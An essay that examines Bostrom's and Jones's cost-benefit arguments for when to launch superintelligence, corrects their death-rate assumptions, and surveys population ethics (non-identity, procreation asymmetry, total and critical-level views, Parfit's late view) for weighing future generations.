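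But the formula greatly exaggerates how many people die during the wait. It converts an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, at which about 960 million people would die in five years. The actual number is about 310 million, because most people alive are young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day corresponds to a rate of 0.76% a year. Correcting this raises the figure for waiting to 1,244 years.

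| What a successful launch brings | Launch now | Wait, 2.5% die each year | Wait, 310 million die in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 years of life | 1,260 | 1,141 | 1,244 |
| 1,400 years of life, discounted at 3% a year | 29.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| No longer life | 36 | 37.2 | 37.2 |

Launching now still gives the longer average life when success brings 1,400 years, because it leads to fewer expected deaths. An immediate launch kills 820 million people in expectation. If the authority waits, 310 million die before the launch, and an 8% risk to the remaining 7.9 billion adds about 630 million expected deaths. Waiting therefore means that about 120 million more people lose their chance of a very long life.

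With a 3% discount rate on one's own future, the corrected figures for launching now and for waiting are nearly equal. If a successful launch doesn't lengthen life, waiting is better, because the people who die in the meantime would not have lived longer with an earlier launch. For launching now to be the better choice, success would have to add about 80 years to each survivor's life using the actual number of deaths, or 13 years using the constant death rate.

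The correction also makes safety progress matter much more. If 2.5% of people died each year, launching now would be better even if five years of research eliminated the risk. At the actual death rate, waiting is better if research brings the risk below about 6.8%. The decision therefore depends on whether five more years would reduce the risk to 8% or to 6%, and no forecast or safety test is precise enough to tell.

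Bostrom's general finding that the best delays are short is equally sensitive to the assumed death rate. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, putting a death rate of 0.76% into his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The delay would be slightly shorter in practice, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

### Old and young people

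People of different ages have conflicting interests that the average does not show. Under the constant-rate formula, a person with nine years left can expect 1,260 years from an immediate launch and 743 if the authority waits. For a person with sixty years left, the figures are 1,260 and 1,190. Both would prefer to launch now, but the older person would lose much more from a delay.

The constant rate is especially inaccurate for the young. It implies that someone with sixty years left has a 1.7% chance of dying each year, more than twenty times Bostrom's figure for healthy people in their early twenties. At Bostrom's rate, a 20-year-old has less than a 0.4% chance of dying during the five-year wait, while the wait lowers their risk from the launch by two percentage points. They can expect 1,288 years if the authority waits and 1,260 if it launches now. So the young should want a delay, while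 the old should prefer an immediate launch.

On these assumptions, waiting is better for anyone whose chance of dying within the next five years is below about 2.5%. That probably includes most people under fifty, and so a majority of everyone alive. Launching now gives more years of life on average only because the minority who would die during the wait lose so much. An authority that maximized total years of life would therefore launch immediately, even though most people would probably vote to wait if they considered only their own survival.

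This is also a reason to care who makes the decision. Bostrom worries that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to gain from another delay, so that the launch never comes. An ailing leader with little time left and the power to decide alone could instead rush the launch.

### Giving priority to the worst off

Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, offers one way to settle the conflict. Bostrom thinks it favours an earlier launch. People who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them can't wait for better odds. On average, poor people also have fewer years left than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations.

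For the old and the young, the answer depends on what makes someone badly off:

| Who counts as worse off | Effect on the launch date |
| --- | --- |
| People with few years left | Earlier, because the old get more weight |
| People who have lived few years so far | Later, because the young get more weight |
| People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
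| People who may die before about seventy | Considerably later |

Bostrom rejects the idea that a person has a weaker claim simply because they have already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to favor the 10-year-old for having lived fewer years so far, since either would live to 50 with the dose and to 30 without it.

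He also rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, on which life after about seventy adds little. He argues that people may believe this because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. Even today, many old people value their remaining time highly. In one study, over two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over refused to trade more than a month out of a year of life for excellent health.

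These are good reasons not to disregard the old, but one can argue for protecting the young without holding the full-cup view. Someone might think that death at 20 is a greater misfortune than death at 85, even if both people would have enjoyed the years they lost. That person can value life extension for everyone and still object to an early launch that puts the young at risk to rescue the old. Bostrom's treatment example doesn't test the belief that dying younger is worse, because both of his patients would die at the same age.

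### Richer lives and longer lives

A successful launch could also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk that would justify. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the value of additional consumption falls as people get richer. If doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of well-being, growth can keep making a rich society better off indefinitely. But if well-being has a ceiling, people in rich countries may already be fairly close to it, and even unlimited wealth would improve their lives only slightly.

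In the simplest model in the 2023 draft of *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the ratio of the 10% growth to the 1% risk. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth six times a year's consumption. If well-being has no ceiling, society should use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being has a ceiling and levels off moderately fast, society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society shouldn't start at all, whether or not well-being has a ceiling.

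Jones then considers a single gamble, which more closely resembles launching a superintelligence. The table shows the highest risk of extinction at which adopting AI is still worthwhile. His parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Well-being has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1, although at 1.01 the ceiling is very high.

| γ | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
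| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, hardly any amount of wealth justifies a 10% risk of extinction. Longer life can justify more risk because its benefits are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Someone with enough to eat gains little from a second dinner but may gain a great deal from another healthy decade. In Jones's example, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With a net discount of 1% a year, the rate at which the future loses value falls from 2% to 1.5%. That alone justifies a risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%, by much the same reasoning as Bostrom's.

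Jones puts a ceiling on the value of consumption within each year, but not on the value of additional years. Someone who thought that well-being over a whole life also levelled off would accept much less risk for a longer life. His calculation also includes people born later. In his model, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but in one example raises it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because later generations would live longer too.

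The case for accepting AI risk in exchange for growth is even weaker if the economy can grow without advanced AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year to Jones's simple model. In one case this shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the later yearly risk by 5% or 10%. The pause is worthwhile only if additional consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts risk by 10%.

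### Paying for safety without waiting

Jones's 2025 estimate, which supports heavy spending on AI safety, is compatible with Bostrom's case for an early launch because they address different questions. Jones takes the date of the danger as given and asks how much people should pay to reduce it, while Bostrom takes the speed of safety progress as given and asks when to launch. A society that accepted both arguments could spend a large share of national income on safety and still launch fairly soon.

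The hope of a very long life strengthens the case for spending on research. In the invented decision, research that lowered the risk from 10% to 8% without any delay would add 28 years to everyone's life expectancy. Waiting five years for the same reduction would shorten life expectancy by 16 years, even with the corrected number of deaths. More money could also shorten the wait. In Bostrom's table, if the initial risk is 80% and research cuts it by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best delay falls from 13.8 years to 4.6.

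Jones left such investment out of his model of growth and extinction. He cautions in Stanford GSB Insights' *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (2024) that the model's results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

Safety research that doesn't speed up AI development can still backfire if it makes companies willing to launch sooner. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, and that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. A company that would never launch at a risk of 60% might do so if a safety technique lowered the risk to 30%. Without that technique, nobody would have faced any risk from the company's system.

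### Whether the medicine would arrive and reach everyone

The 1,400-year figure depends on a superintelligence that obeys its makers and on treatments that stop ageing, work in old bodies and reach the whole world. Bostrom calls his assumption conservative because it still includes most accidental deaths and excludes more radical possibilities, such as copying minds onto computers. But he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to spread. Those obstacles could also delay treatments that a superintelligence designed.

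A delay in the treatments alone would not change the answer much. If they arrived ten years after any successful launch, postponing the launch by five years would still postpone them by five years. Unequal access matters more. In the invented decision, waiting would give the higher average if fewer than roughly one person in fifteen ever received the treatment. If one in ten received it, launching now would give the higher average, but the other nine would do better by waiting. Unequal access also weakens the prioritarian case for an early launch, which relies on benefits to poor and sick people, because they are among those most likely to miss out.

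Medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom writes that if we were confident ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a much safer launch. He estimates how such a breakthrough would change the best delay, but not how likely it is. Anyone who thinks it has a good chance of happening within a few decades should favour a longer delay than those in his main tables.

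He also treats immediate death as the worst result in his calculations. But a launch could leave people alive under a permanent tyranny or in some other condition worse than death. Suppose a launch had a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life as bad as present life is good. That would subtract 14 years from its expected value, nearly the whole advantage of an early launch in the corrected calculation. Waiting would help if five more years made such an outcome less likely.

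### What people want besides a longer life

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis replaces people's actual wishes with a narrow concern for their own well-being. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept a serious risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. Many want their children to grow up, and many want humanity to continue after their own deaths. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about asking people for their consent.

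Bostrom expects the effects of people's care for relatives on when they want to launch to roughly cancel out. A grandmother who would gain from an immediate launch might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want to launch sooner for hers. This canceling out is plausible within families, although parents may well care more about their children's survival than the children care about theirs.

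A wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way, because hardly anyone has the opposite wish. Even a weak wish can change the answer. In the corrected calculation, a person's expected lifespan is 1,260 years if the launch happens now and 1,244 if it is delayed, a difference of about 1%. Anyone willing to give up that much to raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 92% should wait. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may care about possible future generations, but his models leave out such preferences.

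Bostrom and Jones also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same odds in both cases, but only the first could end humanity. Jones notes that many people feel the two are not equally bad, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

### How others might use the argument

Häggström is most worried about policymakers. He thinks Bostrom has already prepared an excuse. If critics call the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can answer that he only worked out what follows from one moral view. Meanwhile, readers who want to move fast can cite a famous author on existential risk. Häggström names Anthropic's Dario Amodei as someone the paper might encourage.

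Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls the launch date and attempts to change it have other effects. He later added that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people, and that he sees this restriction as one possible part of a more complete view. Philosophers often examine one consideration at a time, and the possibility of misuse doesn't make an argument wrong. But Häggström's criticism of the presentation has some merit. The paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without repeating in that sentence that the comparison depends on counting only existing people.

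Bostrom defends haste as a policy mainly by listing many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power might keep growing during the pause, so that progress afterwards came in a sudden, more dangerous burst. A temporary halt might become permanent, or need an enforcement system that later served a tyranny. He thinks a voluntary pause by the leading developer is less prone to these problems, since it ends when a competitor catches up.

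All of these are real possibilities, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them. Rushing towards superintelligence carries several similar risks, since it could also provoke rival states, concentrate power and leave no time to correct mistakes. He offers no comparable list of ways faster development could go wrong, although his advice to move swiftly needs one just as much.

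## Deciding whether people who would never be born count

Bostrom's case for an early launch counts only people who are already alive. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to also count people who would never be born if humanity died out. The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believe the opposite.

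Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. If only deaths matter, he was wrong, because with 8.2 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion and the second would kill another 82 million. But he reasoned that survivors of the first war could rebuild. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of its history could still lie ahead. Warren (2019) reports in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes* that psychologists have since put the comparison to the public.

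Anyone who agrees with Parfit has to explain how the absence of people can be bad when nobody is there to miss out. Those who disagree have to explain why happy lives in the far future give humanity no reason to survive, when almost everyone thinks that miserable lives would be a reason for regret. They also have the surprisingly difficult task of explaining why it is wrong to leave later generations a damaged world.

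### People who owe their lives to a bad decision

Suppose a government hands its economy to a poorly tested AI system because waiting for a safe one would cost slightly more. Nobody can switch the system off. Two centuries later, a billion people live under its control. They are poor, they usually die at about 50, and they have no say in how their society works, but their lives are still worth living. If the government had waited, a billion people would have lived in freedom to 90.

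If the government had waited, different people would have lived, because a large change in policy, like a disaster, affects who is born. Sinclair (2020) explains in *Why should we care if humans die out?* that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, and that a slightly later conception would have produced someone else. According to Handfield in *A good exit*, perhaps a century after any policy decision, probably nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. The people under the bad AI system therefore can't complain that the government made their lives worse, since they would never have lived if it had waited.

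Parfit named this the non-identity problem. His last article, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), illustrates it with two women. Clare can conceive a child now who will die at 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait, although conceiving now would not be worse for the child she would have. Sarah can only have a child who will die at 40, and most people think it is permissible for her to have one if the child's life is likely to be well worth living.

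Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, which undermines the claim that Clare violates her child's rights or fails to respect the child. If Clare acts wrongly and Sarah doesn't, the reason must be that Clare could have had another child with a better life. Similarly, the objection to the hasty government has to refer to the people who would have lived in freedom, even though they never exist.

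The philosopher David Boonin accepts that such choices are not wrong. He compares them to keeping money that could have saved a distant child's life, which makes the world worse but many people think is permissible. His position also permits a society to choose an energy policy that will kill tens of thousands of people in five hundred years, just to live slightly better now. Parfit replies that the comparison with charity works only when the better option requires a sacrifice. If Clare could wait without anyone having to sacrifice anything, she could not use the excuse that morality demands too much, and conceiving now would still seem wrong.

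In the AI example, we can compare a billion people with a billion others who would have been better off. Parfit's original principle for such cases was that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life. This principle implies that the hasty government made the worse choice, but it does not apply to extinction, where one outcome contains nobody. Someone can therefore want whoever lives two centuries from now to live well and still see no loss if nobody lives then.

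### Making people happy and making happy people

Glannon, in *A world without us*, applies a strict person-affecting view to extinction. On this view, a slow extinction would be worse than a quick one for the people who went through it, because more of them would suffer, and for longer. Possible people have no interests and no claim to exist, so for their sake it does not matter whether humanity ends sooner or later.

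On this view, we still have reasons to postpone extinction. The last generation would lose more than years of life, because many of its projects depend on successors. Some generation has to be the last, but Handfield points out that postponement benefits the people who would otherwise have been last, even if the eventual loss is just as large, and that the people who take their place have no complaint, because they would not have existed without the delay.

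The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*). Many people hold this view and also believe it is wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defines this combination, the procreation asymmetry, as the view that we are required not to create miserable people but are not required to create happy ones.

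The asymmetry fits how most of us think about having children. A couple who know that any child of theirs would live in constant agony have a strong reason not to conceive, while a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by choosing not to. It is hard to find a general principle behind both judgments. Never existing would not have been better for the child in agony, because there would have been no child to be better off. A strict person-affecting view therefore fails to explain even the reason not to conceive that child, which hardly anyone disputes.

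Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, examines three attempts to repair it by restricting whose well-being matters:

- **Presentism** counts only people who exist now. It gives no reason to avoid creating a child who will suffer. In the invented launch decision, it would ignore even the 660 million children born during a five-year wait, if the late launch then killed them.
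- **Actualism** counts everyone who ever lives, given what we actually do. Suppose we must create either someone who suffers for 25 years or someone else who suffers for 50. If we create the first, only that person counts, and we should have created the second. If we create the second, we should have created the first.
- **Asymmetrical necessitarianism** counts everyone's suffering, but counts happiness only for people who will exist whatever we do. This gives the right answer about both couples. It gives Clare no reason to wait, however, because neither of her possible children will exist whatever she does.

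None of the three can explain why Clare should wait, so none can explain what is wrong with the hasty AI policy. To criticise Clare, we need to consider the happiness of people who never live, which all three allow us to ignore.

### Whether adding a person can be neutral

The economist and philosopher John Broome uses the term "intuition of neutrality" for the belief that adding people is neither good nor bad in itself. This belief is about how good outcomes are, whereas the asymmetry is usually a claim about what we should do. Broome's *Should We Value Population?* (2005) shows how much of ordinary policy depends on the intuition. For example, nobody working out the value of a crash barrier counts the descendants that the people it saves may go on to have, even though those descendants' combined well-being will usually be far greater than that of the people saved.

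Broome spent years arguing against the intuition even though he found it attractive. His main objection is that it leads to a contradiction. Suppose that a couple can have no child, a child whose lifetime well-being is 5, or the same child at 8, and that nobody else is affected. If adding the child is neutral at both levels, each outcome with a child is exactly as good as having no child, so the two must be equally good. But the outcome at 8 is clearly better, because the child is better off and nobody is worse off.

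A defender can answer that "neutral" does not mean "equally good". Perhaps having the child is neither better nor worse than having no child, and the two outcomes are simply not comparable in value. Both levels can then be incomparable with childlessness while 8 remains better than 5. This removes the contradiction, but it causes trouble when a new life comes with a cost or benefit to someone else:

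| Outcome | Ann | Child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | Never exists |
| B | 10 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 8 |

C is better than B, because the child gains three units and Ann loses only one. If A were better than C, A would also have to be better than B. But B only adds a child to A, which is supposed to be neutral. So A is not better than C, even though Ann is worse off in C. The only other difference between A and C is the added child, so an addition that is supposed to be neutral has offset Ann's loss.

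The same reasoning can imply that extinction is no worse than survival, even though extinction kills everyone alive. Suppose that everyone alive has a lifetime well-being of 10 if humanity survives and 4 if a catastrophe kills them early, and that survival adds a huge number of later people at 5. In a third outcome, people alive today also get only 4, but the later people get 8. With enough later people, this is better than ordinary survival. If survival were better than extinction, the third outcome would be better than extinction too. But it differs from extinction only by adding people, so it cannot be better. Survival is therefore not better than extinction.

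Harvard University's summary of a Broome lecture, *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*, calls this "greedy" neutrality. Broome suggested that it is probably a reason to give up the intuition of neutrality, although every policy that affects population would then require a judgment about the value of the people it adds or removes. Wlodek Rabinowicz replies in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) that neutrality is defensible if interpreted correctly. But the extinction example is a serious problem for anyone who adopts neutrality in order to say that extinction is bad only because it kills the living. On the incomparability reading, they can't even say that extinction makes the outcome worse overall.

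### Adding up well-being

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, whether that well-being comes in existing lives or new ones. Having no child adds 0, having a child with well-being of 5 adds 5, and having a child with well-being of 8 adds 8, so Clare should wait. The government with the untested AI should wait too. If later lives would be good on balance, extinction is far worse than a war that leaves survivors, as Parfit thought.

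The view also draws support from two questions that its opponents find hard to answer. The first is why good years ahead are part of the reason to save someone's life but would count for nothing in a new life. The second is why a child's future misery is a reason not to create that child, if the child's future happiness is not a reason to do so. Frick, who rejects the total view, thinks any acceptable defence of the asymmetry must answer both questions.

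Counting possible people can reverse the hypothetical launch decision. With the corrected number of deaths and 1,400-year lives, waiting five years means each living person loses about 16 years of life on average, or about 130 billion years in all. Waiting also raises the chance of later generations from 90% to 92%. If later people live for 80 years each and their years are as good as ours, the higher chance outweighs the loss if at least 81 billion births would follow a successful launch, which would take about six centuries at today's birth rate.

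The total view implies what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. However many people have excellent lives, the existence of some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit gives the example of a million people at well-being level 1,000 and a hundred billion at level 1. The second population has a hundred times as much total well-being, but nobody in it has a life much better than no life at all.

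The average view avoids this because it ranks outcomes by well-being per person. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each life's well-being and then add up the results. Bykvist (2007) describes Broome's version, in which this amount is the level at which adding a life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. That level is somewhat above the point where a life is neutral for the person living it. The table uses an illustrative critical level of 2.

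| Measure | A million people at 1,000 | A hundred billion people at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Average | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total above a critical level of 2 | 998 million | −100 billion |

The average view and the critical-level view also have strange results. If ten people are at level 10, adding one person in torment at −5 lowers the average to 8.6, while adding ten people with decent lives at level 5 lowers it to 7.5. On the average view, it would therefore be better to add the person in torment. With a critical level of 2, adding a hundred people at level 1 counts as −100, while adding one person in torment at −50 counts as only −52, so adding the person in torment is again better. A critical level also makes only one level of well-being neutral, while the intuition of neutrality covers a wide range of ordinary lives.

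These views can also disagree about extinction. On a critical-level view, human extinction would be better than another million years of lives that people were glad to have but that fell just below the critical level. On the average view, survival is good if later lives raise the average wellbeing across all of history and bad if they lower it, however much people enjoy those lives.

The repugnant conclusion is a weaker objection to preventing extinction than it may seem. It is about exchanging a high quality of life for a larger number of people, and someone can refuse every such exchange and still think it would be terrible to lose a future full of excellent lives. To reject that belief too, they need a reason to think that adding happy people is not good at all.

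### Frick's conditional reasons

Johann Frick offers such a reason. He thinks earlier defenders of the asymmetry went wrong by accepting the total view's idea that well-being is something to produce, and then limiting whose well-being they counted. In his view, well-being matters because people matter. If someone exists and is unhappy, we have a reason to regret it for that person's sake, but if a happy person never exists, there is nobody for whose sake we could regret it.

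He uses promises as his model. We have a reason not to make a promise we can't keep, but being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it. Similarly, someone without a working oxygen mask has a reason not to climb Everest, but owning a good mask is not in itself a reason to go. Making the promise or starting the climb creates a need that we may or may not be able to meet. We have reason to avoid creating needs we can't meet, but not to create needs just to meet them.

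For children, Frick states the reason as a conditional: *if I create a person, I should make sure that this person's life is at least worth living*. The reason applies to the whole conditional, so I can comply either by having a child whose life is worth living or by having no child. If the child's life could not be worth living, I can comply only by having no child, which explains why we should not create miserable people. Having no child also complies when the life would be worth living, so there is no duty to have the child.

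A further principle, which deals with Clare, is that if we are going to create someone, we have a reason to create the person whose life will go better. This is a reason to choose one child over another, but not a reason to have a child in the first place. In Broome's example, the couple may have no child or a child with a wellbeing of 8, but they should not have the child at 5 when 8 is possible. If 5 were the best they could do, they could have that child. So whether an option is acceptable depends on what else is available. Frick accepts this, though many theories of rational choice forbid it.

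On Frick's view, the hasty AI policy is wrong because a billion people will be alive two centuries later in any case, and it is better that they be people with better lives. The view gives no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of happy people who would otherwise never live. Frick still considers human survival important, because he thinks humanity itself is valuable.

Frick's argument, a later version of which appeared as *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), has many critics. Aaron (2022) argues that the parallels with promises and similar cases fail, and that one can act for people's sake and still have reasons to create them. *Against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he separates reasons about states of affairs from reasons about people. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's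 Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find his account more plausible than earlier ones but criticise its explanation of the asymmetry.

The promise analogy seems the weakest part. Keeping a promise is valuable mainly because somebody is owed it, so there is no point in making a promise just to keep it. A happy life seems good for the person who lives it, whether or not anybody owed it to them. Frick can reply that this goodness gives us reasons only once the person exists, but a defender of the total view will say that this is the point in dispute. Even if the analogy fails, the asymmetry could still be true. Aaron has since proposed another explanation of it in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023).

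### What the asymmetry implies for the long term

A real future would contain both good and bad lives, and nobody can predict the mixture with certainty. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, asks what someone who accepts the asymmetry should do in such cases. In his simplest example, Adam stands for the present generation and has a life at level 10. We can leave Adam as the only person, or add Eve and Cain with good lives and Abel with a slightly bad one (−1), without making Adam worse off.

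Abel would have a complaint if we created him, Eve and Cain, and nobody would have a complaint if we didn't. If complaints are all that matter, we should never create the three of them. The same reasoning would count in favour of human extinction, because any long future will include some bad lives. Thomas thinks it more plausible that the happiness of Eve and Cain can justify creating Abel, even though it can't require us to create anyone.

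Suppose that all three new people would have good lives, but that adding them would lower Adam's level from 10 to 9. On what Thomas calls a hard view, we should not add them, because the living should not lose anything for the sake of people who need never exist. On a soft view, we may add them but don't have to. A separate distinction, between wide and narrow views, concerns cases like Clare's. On a wide view, we should generally replace later people with others who would be better off, even if Adam loses something. On a narrow view, only Adam's loss matters, as long as the later people's lives are good either way.

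Thomas works out the combination of wide and hard, which he thinks is probably the most popular. To compare two options, we add up three things:

1. the well-being of people who will exist under both options;
2. the well-being of people who exist under only one option, counting equal numbers on each side;
3. the well-being of any extra people under the option with the larger population, but only if their lives would be bad.

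When the results are uncertain, we use expected numbers and expected well-being instead.

Waiting makes later generations two percentage points more likely, which raises the expected number of future people. If their lives would be good, the asymmetry gives these additional people no weight in the third step. On a hard view, the authority should therefore launch now to give the living their 16 extra years. On a soft view, it may either launch now or wait.

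The second step can reverse this. Suppose that a successful launch would be followed by 200 billion people living 80 years each, and that five more years of research would make their lives 1% better. If an immediate launch has a 90% chance of success, this improvement is worth about 144 billion years of present-quality life, more than the 130 billion years the living would lose by waiting. So a small improvement in later people's lives can justify waiting, even though an increase in their chance of existing cannot.

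The far future therefore still matters under the asymmetry, but the focus shifts from whether there will be a future to what it will be like. Thomas concludes that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. For AI policy, that would make preventing permanent tyranny or large-scale suffering the priority, and extinction would matter mainly because of the people it would kill.

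### Existence as a benefit

Parfit's last article begins with a choice close to the one Bostrom describes. Suppose we discover how to live for a thousand years, but the treatment makes us infertile. Everyone takes it, and human history ends when the last of us dies. Although nobody has been made worse off, Parfit thought the outcome would probably be very much worse than if humanity had continued, and that we would have acted wrongly.

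In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit believed that judgments about people who might never be born required an impersonal principle. In an unfinished article that he submitted the day before he died, he tried to base them on what is good for people. His central claim is that existing can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. "Better" compares two conditions of the same person, and a person who never exists isn't in any condition. But a happy life contains things that are good in themselves, such as friendship, and these are good for the person who has them whatever the alternative was.

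Parfit defends this by starting with harm. If we create Sam and he suffers for fifty years, his life is clearly bad for him, even though he would not have been better off unborn. Nearly everyone who accepts the asymmetry agrees. But if a life can be bad for someone without being worse for them than never existing, it is hard to see why a life could not be good for someone in the same way. One may still think that avoiding harm matters more than benefiting people, but Parfit regards that as a difference of degree.

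He then asks whether an outcome is *less good* for people, rather than whether it is *worse* for them. Conceiving now does less good for Clare's short-lived child than waiting would do for the child she would have later, even though the first child is not worse off for existing. The hasty AI policy does much less good for the people who live under it than the safe one would have done for others. Thousand-year lives would be far less good for the last generation than humanity's survival would be for everyone who came later.

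Some philosophers accept that existence can be a benefit but give it less weight than an ordinary benefit to someone who will exist anyway. Parfit argues that this leads in a circle:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Lives to 60 | Lives to 80 | Never exists |
| B | Lives to 80 | Never exists | Lives to 60 |
| C | Never exists | Lives to 60 | Lives to 80 |

Moving from A to B gives Tom twenty more years. It also replaces Dick's 80-year life with Harry's 60-year life, but that loss gets less weight, so B comes out better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C, even though the three outcomes seem equally good, since each contains one life of 60 years and one of 80. This is a strong objection to ranking outcomes in this way, but it is less damaging to a rule about what we should *do*. Parfit allows that we might be right to give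 a smaller benefit to people who already exist, even when this makes the outcome worse. He warns that if every generation did so, they might together "wreck the Earth".

If existence is a benefit, the repugnant conclusion returns, because enough tiny benefits could add up to more than a few large ones. Parfit answers that an outcome can be better in two ways, by benefiting people more in total and by benefiting each person more. A hundred billion people at level 1 have the larger total, but a million people at level 1,000 each have a thousand times as much, and he thinks this plausibly matters more. He gives no formula for weighing the two, and leaves open whether a hundred people at level 100 are better than two hundred at 75. He admits that more complicated arguments for the repugnant conclusion might still succeed.

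The proposal makes it much harder to dismiss possible people by claiming that nothing can be good or bad for them. It does not refute Frick, who accepts that creating a happy person benefits that person and denies only that this gives us a reason to do it. The remaining disagreement is about whether a benefit can be a reason for creating the person who would receive it. No argument has settled this yet, and an authority that finds both answers plausible can't treat either the total view or the asymmetry as established.

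### Who counts on each view

The table covers the case where the survivable catastrophe leaves later people with poor lives that are still worth living, and where a better policy would have led to the same number of people, but different individuals.

| View | Who counts if humanity goes extinct | Who counts if people survive in a damaged world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presentism | People alive today | People alive today |
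| Strict person-affecting view | Everyone alive when it happens | Everyone alive when it happens, and later people who would have existed anyway |
| Asymmetry with a wide answer to non-identity, including conditional reasons | Everyone alive when it happens, and miserable people whose existence it prevents | Everyone alive when it happens, the later people, and the better-off people who could have lived instead |
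| Total view | Everyone alive when it happens, and all later people who could have lived | Everyone who lives or could have lived |
| Average view | The same people as on the total view, but only through their effect on the average | The same people as on the total view, but only through their effect on the average |
| Critical-level view | The same people as on the total view, but possible lives below the critical level count in favour of extinction | The same people as on the total view, but added lives below the critical level make the outcome worse |
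| Parfit's late view | The same people as on the total view, with weight for how much each person benefits | The same people as on the total view, with weight for how much each person benefits |

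## Weighting future lives by number, survival odds and date

Someone who counts possible people still has to decide how much weight to give them against the eight billion people alive today. That depends on how many there would be, how long humanity is likely to last, and whether a life counts for less because it comes later. Depending on which plausible answers one chooses, the whole future is worth anywhere from a few centuries of human life to more than a trillion trillion lives.

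### Safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives are lost through slow technological progress if every possible life counts. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If each person lived about a century, every second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives. If simulated minds count too, and computers around each star ran as many as seems technically possible, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

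Despite the losses from delay, Bostrom argued that safety should take priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades removes only a tiny fraction of what humanity could do with them, while extinction removes everything. If the usable future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the invented decision, the authority could cut the risk by two percentage points by delaying five years.

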